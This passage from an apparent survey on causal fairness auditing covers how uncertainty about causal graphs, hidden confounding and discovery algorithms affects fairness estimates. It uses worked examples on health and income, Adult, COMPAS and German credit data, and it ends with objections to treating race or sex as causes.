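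Suppose a survey records each person's group A (0 or 1), health X and income Y, and nothing affects A. In one possible story, being in group 1 raises health by 1 unit, each unit of health raises income by 0.5, and being in group 1 also raises income directly by 0.2:

X = A + e₁

Y = 0.5X + 0.2A + e₂.

Here e₁ and e₂ are independent Gaussian noise terms with variances 1 and 0.75. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 0.7A + 0.5e₁ + e₂. The total effect of A on income is 0.7, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.5 goes through health.

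In the other story, income affects health:

Y = 0.7A + e₃

X = 0.5Y + 0.65A + e₄,

where e₃ and e₄ are independent Gaussian noise, again with variances of 1 and 0.75. In both stories, average health is A and average income is 0.7A. Within each group, health and income each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. These numbers completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two stories produce the same records. But in the second story, the whole effect of 0.7 is direct. Someone who accepts health as a reason for income differences would object to a gap of 0.2 in one story and 0.7 in the other.

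The two graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same independences. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are variables with arrows from two causes that are not joined to each other. Here an arrow joins every pair, so neither graph implies any independence. The three arrows can be directed in six ways without creating a cycle, and all six graphs are equivalent, but only two remain if we know that nothing affects A.

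If the relationships are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, an algorithm can detect that an arrow has been fitted backwards, because the errors are uncorrelated with the supposed cause but still depend on it. With Gaussian noise, uncorrelated errors are also independent, so the algorithm cannot tell which direction is correct.

An auditor can report the total effect without knowing how health and income are related. It is 0.7 in both stories because nothing affects A.

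### What hidden common causes add

In a third story, health and income don't affect each other, but an unrecorded factor, such as a childhood illness, affects both. More generally, suppose health raises income by β per unit and hidden factors account for the rest of their correlation. The records fit any value of β if the direct effect is 0.7 − β and the covariance between the two noise terms is 0.5 − β. The direct effect could then be any number, including a negative one.

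If a hidden factor also affects A, the total effect is uncertain too. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example about firing teachers, where A is whether a teacher starts the year with high-scoring or low-scoring students. Schools in rich areas have more high-scoring classes. The firing rates are as follows.

| | High-scoring class | Low-scoring class |
|---|---|---|
| Rich area | 6.75% | 25% |
| Poor area | 2% | 1% |
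| All teachers, as recorded | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All teachers, if everyone had this type of class | 4.4% | 13% |

The recorded rates are equal because most low-scoring classes are in poor areas, where schools rarely fire anyone. An auditor without data on location would find no association between class scores and firing, although giving every teacher a low-scoring class would lead to about three times as many firings as giving every teacher a high-scoring one.

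### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to recover the graph from a table of data, often with added rules such as "nothing affects sex". The PC algorithm (named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour) starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if its two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then uses colliders to direct some of the remaining links. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) adds and removes arrows to improve a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Fast Causal Inference (FCI) resembles PC but allows for hidden common causes.

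Even with unlimited data, these methods generally return a class of graphs. A Markov equivalence class is usually drawn with arrows where all its graphs agree on the direction and plain lines where they don't (Chikahara, 2026, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*). *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) shows that GES leaves such plain lines when applied to the Adult census data.

The algorithms also disagree with each other. *Causal Humility* applies all three to Adult and looks for directed paths to salary. PC finds a direct arrow from sex and further paths through marital status, hours worked and other variables. GES finds a direct arrow from sex but no path from race. FCI finds a fully directed path only from marital status and leaves the roles of race, sex and age unresolved.

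Estimates of the size of the effect vary with the algorithm too. *Fairness-Driven LLM-based Causal Discovery with Active Learning and Dynamic Scoring* (2025) reports a total effect of age, sex and race on salary of 0.386 with PC, 0.214 with GES and 0.008 with its own method, which uses a language model. An organisation that chose its algorithm after seeing these results could make the same data look fair or unfair.

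Causal discovery is harder with small data sets. In the heart-failure study mentioned earlier, which covers only 299 patients, *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* compares the graphs from four algorithms against one drawn up with a medical expert. Of the 27 links in the expert's graph, PC and FCI each found seven, GES found six, and a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise found ten. The estimated direct effect of sex on death was −6.9% with the expert's graph and +3.2% with FCI's.

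That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. With the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects exceeded 39 percentage points. The expert's graph is also a doubtful standard, since it comes from one person and contains cycles, which these algorithms assume are absent. Ferrara argues that expert knowledge must complement causal discovery but warns that experts may disagree.

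*Causal Humility* recommends accepting "unresolved" as a legitimate finding. An auditor should report that an algorithm found no path from race under certain assumptions, rather than that race has no effect. The paper proposes a form for recording whether each claim is stable, sensitive to assumptions or unresolved. This is sensible, though a claim can be stable across algorithms and still be wrong if the data they all use lack a relevant variable. The Adult dataset, for example, has no data on inherited wealth or discrimination by employers.

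### Requiring fairness under every candidate graph

A lender may not need to know which graph is true if its predictor is fair under all of them. In the marriage and income example from the first section, 80% of married applicants and 20% of single ones have high incomes. Suppose the lender approves exactly the high earners. If marriage raises income, making everyone married would give an approval rate of 80%, and making everyone single would give 20%. If income affects marriage instead, both rates would be 50%, because changing people's marital status would not change their incomes. The effect of marriage on approvals is either 60 percentage points or zero, depending on the graph.

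The simplest cautious approach is to use only features that A doesn't affect in any candidate graph. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) tests it on artificial data. With ten variables and a graph learned by GES, average unfairness was 0.264 for a predictor that used every feature, 0.203 for one that left out the protected attribute, and 0.079 for the cautious one. The cautious predictor's unfairness was above zero because GES sometimes makes errors about which features A affects. The cautious approach can also discard a lot of useful information. In the marriage example, the lender would have to ignore income even if marriage has no effect on it.

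Chikahara's method keeps such features but penalises their influence. Its target is interventional fairness, which requires

Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(X_ad = x)) = Pr(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(X_ad = x))

for all values, where X_ad contains the features that people accept as reasons for the decision. Earlier methods, including the one in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024), needed a class of graphs over individual variables. Chikahara instead asks the user to sort the variables into clusters, such as test scores or medical results. Learning how a few clusters are related requires far fewer statistical tests, and each test is a chance to make a mistake.

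The method then lists the sets of clusters it might need to hold constant to estimate the effect of A. In the marriage example, the lender should hold nothing constant if marriage raises income, and hold income constant if income affects marriage. For each set, the method estimates how much the distribution of predictions would change with A. During training, it adds the largest of these changes to the predictor's loss. In this example, the largest change is the 60-point gap, so the lender would have to rely less on income than if it trained the predictor for accuracy alone.

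Chikahara tested the method on Adult, on German credit records and on OULAD, a data set about university students. The table compares the method with an unconstrained predictor. It reports accuracy as the area under the ROC curve and unfairness as a distance between distributions of predictions, where zero is ideal.

| | Adult | German credit | OULAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unconstrained | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.697 |
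| Accuracy, cluster method | 0.829 | 0.760 | 0.660 |
| Unfairness, unconstrained | 0.030 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| Unfairness, cluster method | 0.014 | 0.065 | 0.001 |

On the Adult dataset, two earlier methods both had an unfairness of 0.015, so the new method's advantage there is mainly its higher accuracy. To measure unfairness on real data, Chikahara had to assume that graphs from earlier research were correct, so the results show that the method works if those graphs are right. The guarantee requires that no hidden factor affects any two features, which is doubtful for data on credit or education.

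Auditors can examine the candidate graphs without training a new predictor. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério and colleagues (2026) run causal discovery on many resampled versions of the data and report how counterfactual unfairness varies across the resulting graphs. They also assume no hidden variables. According to *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026), other recent work gives more weight to graphs that fit the data better. Weighting can help if one graph fits badly, but it can't distinguish between equivalent graphs. In the health and income example, equal weights would give an average direct effect of 0.45, which is wrong whichever story is true.

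### Bounds instead of a number

A causal quantity is identifiable if all models with the same graph and data give it the same value. If it isn't identifiable, partial identification finds the range of values consistent with the graph and data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, by Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, applies this to direct, indirect and spurious effects when the recorded variables have a finite number of values.

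The method starts with the class of graphs that FCI returns and removes those that contradict background knowledge. In each remaining graph, it replaces every hidden factor with a hypothetical variable with just enough values to reproduce any pattern in the data. For four yes-or-no variables that share hidden causes, 17 values are enough (2⁴ + 1). An algorithm then generates thousands of models that fit the records, calculates the effect in each and reports the range containing the middle 95% of these effects.

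Rho and colleagues applied this to whether COMPAS gives a defendant a score above 5. The direct effect of being over 30 rather than under 30 was between −23.5 and +0.1 percentage points. The indirect effect of being male rather than female, through criminal records, was between −5.8 and +17.4 points. Intervals this wide rule out little, but they show how much a more precise estimate would depend on assumptions.

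The narrow interval for race is less reassuring, because the graph has no directed path from race to criminal records or to the score. The direct and indirect effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect must account for the entire gap of 25.4 points between black defendants and everyone else. Its interval of 23.5 to 27.7 points is just an interval for that gap. Rho and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. But Plečko and Bareinboim, using a graph in which race affects criminal records, found direct and indirect effects of 6.0 and 7.7 points on COMPAS's predictions.

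The study also considered only one graph for each attribute after applying background knowledge, so its intervals don't reflect uncertainty about the graph. The intervals also aren't strict limits, because they leave out the most extreme 5% of models, and which models count as extreme depends on how the algorithm samples them.

### How much hidden confounding would change the answer

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong hidden common causes would have to be to overturn a finding. In the health and income example, suppose the auditor is sure that health affects income and not the reverse. Let p be the largest plausible correlation, positive or negative, between the two noise terms. The direct effect is then somewhere in the range

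0.2 ± p × √(0.75/(1 − p²)).

| Largest hidden correlation (p) | Range of the direct effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 to 0.29 |
| 0.3 | −0.07 to 0.47 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 |

The range first includes zero when p is about 0.225. The auditor can then ask people who know the subject whether hidden factors could plausibly create a correlation that large. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) calculates similar ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects and uses them to train a predictor that is robust to hidden confounding.

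In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) ask how unfair a counterfactually fair predictor could be if its causal model left out hidden common causes. They first fit a model without hidden common causes and train a predictor on the part of each feature that the model can't explain. They then refit the model with correlated noise, use it to estimate what each person's features would have been with a different protected attribute, and run the predictor on those features. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the two predictions, and search for the noise correlations, up to a limit p, that make it largest.

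They applied this to the law-school data described earlier, with race as the protected attribute. Unfairness rose noticeably as the hidden correlation increased from zero to about 0.1, changed only gradually up to about 0.9, and then rose again. They suspect that small errors in the model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the second. They found a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, using three measures of satisfaction to predict health.

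Kilbertus and colleagues report that the fair predictor remained less unfair than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. However, they didn't measure unfairness in quite the same way for both kinds of predictor. For the ordinary predictors, they measured how far the predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much those predictions would change with race.

A linear model would have given a more reassuring result. If a lender used both health and income as features in the example above, changing A from 0 to 1 would always raise health by 1 and income by 0.7, whatever the hidden correlation between them. The parts of health and income that A doesn't explain would stay the same, so a predictor based on them would remain fair. This is no longer guaranteed if the relationships are curved or a hidden factor affects A.

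Error rates can be calculated without a causal graph, but they too are sensitive to hidden flaws in the data. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) use graphs to describe possible flaws, including wrongly recorded outcomes, people missing from the data, and policies that change the outcome, such as the interest rate a bank charges. The auditor sets a limit on each flaw, and an optimisation program finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data within those limits.

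All 14 standard data sets they examined had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three. On Adult, they trained a predictor to satisfy equalised odds, then allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. The largest possible gap in error rates was then consistent with the data. Small groups help to explain this. If one group's repayers make up 4% of all records, errors in 5% of the records could affect every one of them, and the group's true positive rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

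Across the data sets, demographic parity was the least sensitive measure because it doesn't use the outcome. Equalised odds was more sensitive than either error rate alone, and measures based on precision were the most sensitive. These results are worst cases, so they don't show that any particular audit was wrong. An auditor can narrow the range by adding assumptions. For instance, if recording errors depend only on group and true outcome, the data determine the false negative rate exactly. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

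### When decision-makers hold different graphs

In *Implementing Causal Perception*, Álvarez measures disagreement about the graph rather than resolving it. The method takes two people's causal models of the same variables, sets a variable such as sex to the same value in both, and compares the distributions they predict.

The two observers described earlier, who disagree about the direct arrow from sex to the outcome, are simulated loan officers. Álvarez fitted their models to 700 applicants in the German credit data and tested them on another 300. Each officer approves applicants whose predicted chance of being a good risk is at least 70%.

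| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24.0% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
| Gap in true positive rates | −56.7 points | −13.4 points |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers made different decisions about 65 of the 300 applicants, although their predictions were about equally accurate. An applicant's chance of a loan could therefore depend heavily on which officer handled the application. But both sets of predictions were barely better than guessing, so the size of the disagreement may be weak evidence of how much competent lenders would disagree. The experiment also compares two decision rules, one of which uses sex directly, rather than two judgements of the same decision.

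With a threshold of 0.1, the officers counted as disagreeing under two measures of the distance between their predicted distributions, but not under a third. Álvarez recommends reporting all three.

More data could settle this dispute, unlike the one about health and income. Removing an arrow implies an independence that the auditor can test, provided there are no hidden common causes. In the German data, the estimated weight on the arrow was 0.383, about two standard errors from zero, so 700 applicants were barely enough to tell whether it exists.

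### Can race or sex be a cause?

All these methods assume that the protected attribute belongs in a causal graph. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged this assumption in a 2018 article. Under the usual test, a decision is discriminatory if it would have been different had only the person's race changed. She argued that this test treats race as a detachable trait, when much of what makes someone black or white is how society treats them.

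Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal graphs. They hold that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is. Similarly, having a spouse is part of being married, not an effect of it, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if a single person became married but still had no spouse. If some supposed effects of sex are like this, the "direct effect of sex" may have no clear meaning, however much data an auditor has.

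Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart made a related objection to counterfactual fairness in 2021. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains it, anyone who imagines a person with a different social attribute must first say what the category is and what changing it would involve, and people disagree about both. The guide also describes an alternative to causal graphs, a diagram of the features that make up a category. It would show what people are arguing about when they call a practice discriminatory but wouldn't estimate how much the practice affects anyone.

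One reply is to intervene on a proxy that people can change, as in experiments with names on job applications. Such an experiment gives a clear answer even if race is entirely a social status, because it tests how an employer responds to a signal of that status. But its scope is narrow, and a name can also suggest social class. Leavitt's reply covers somewhat more, because a researcher can also vary features that usually accompany race.

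In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) use "backtracking" counterfactuals to ask what different starting conditions would have led to another decision. The person's race or sex and all causal mechanisms stay the same. In their example, an employer offers a job to anyone who is in the majority group or has a qualification score X above zero. Scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups.

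A minority applicant can get an offer only with a score above zero, while any score is enough for a majority applicant. Among the imagined situations that lead to an offer, the average score is therefore 0.8 for minority applicants and 0 for majority applicants. Bynum and colleagues count this as unequal opportunity. Their group criterion requires

P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′) for every decision y and all groups g and g′,

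where S contains the changeable features that represent opportunity, and an asterisk marks values in the imagined situation. They also measure effort. A minority applicant with a score of −1 would have to raise it by at least 1 to get an offer, while a majority applicant with the same score already has one.

This answers the objection that nobody can make sense of changing a person's race. It doesn't establish whether race caused the decision, a legal question that American plaintiffs usually have to address in disparate-treatment cases. Someone must also decide which features people can change and whether the qualification score partly reflects unequal access to resources. In this simple example, comparing the scores of the people who received offers would reveal the same problem without any counterfactuals. In more complicated cases the method needs a causal model of the other features,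 so an auditor who doesn't know whether health affects income or income affects health still has to choose one of these assumptions.
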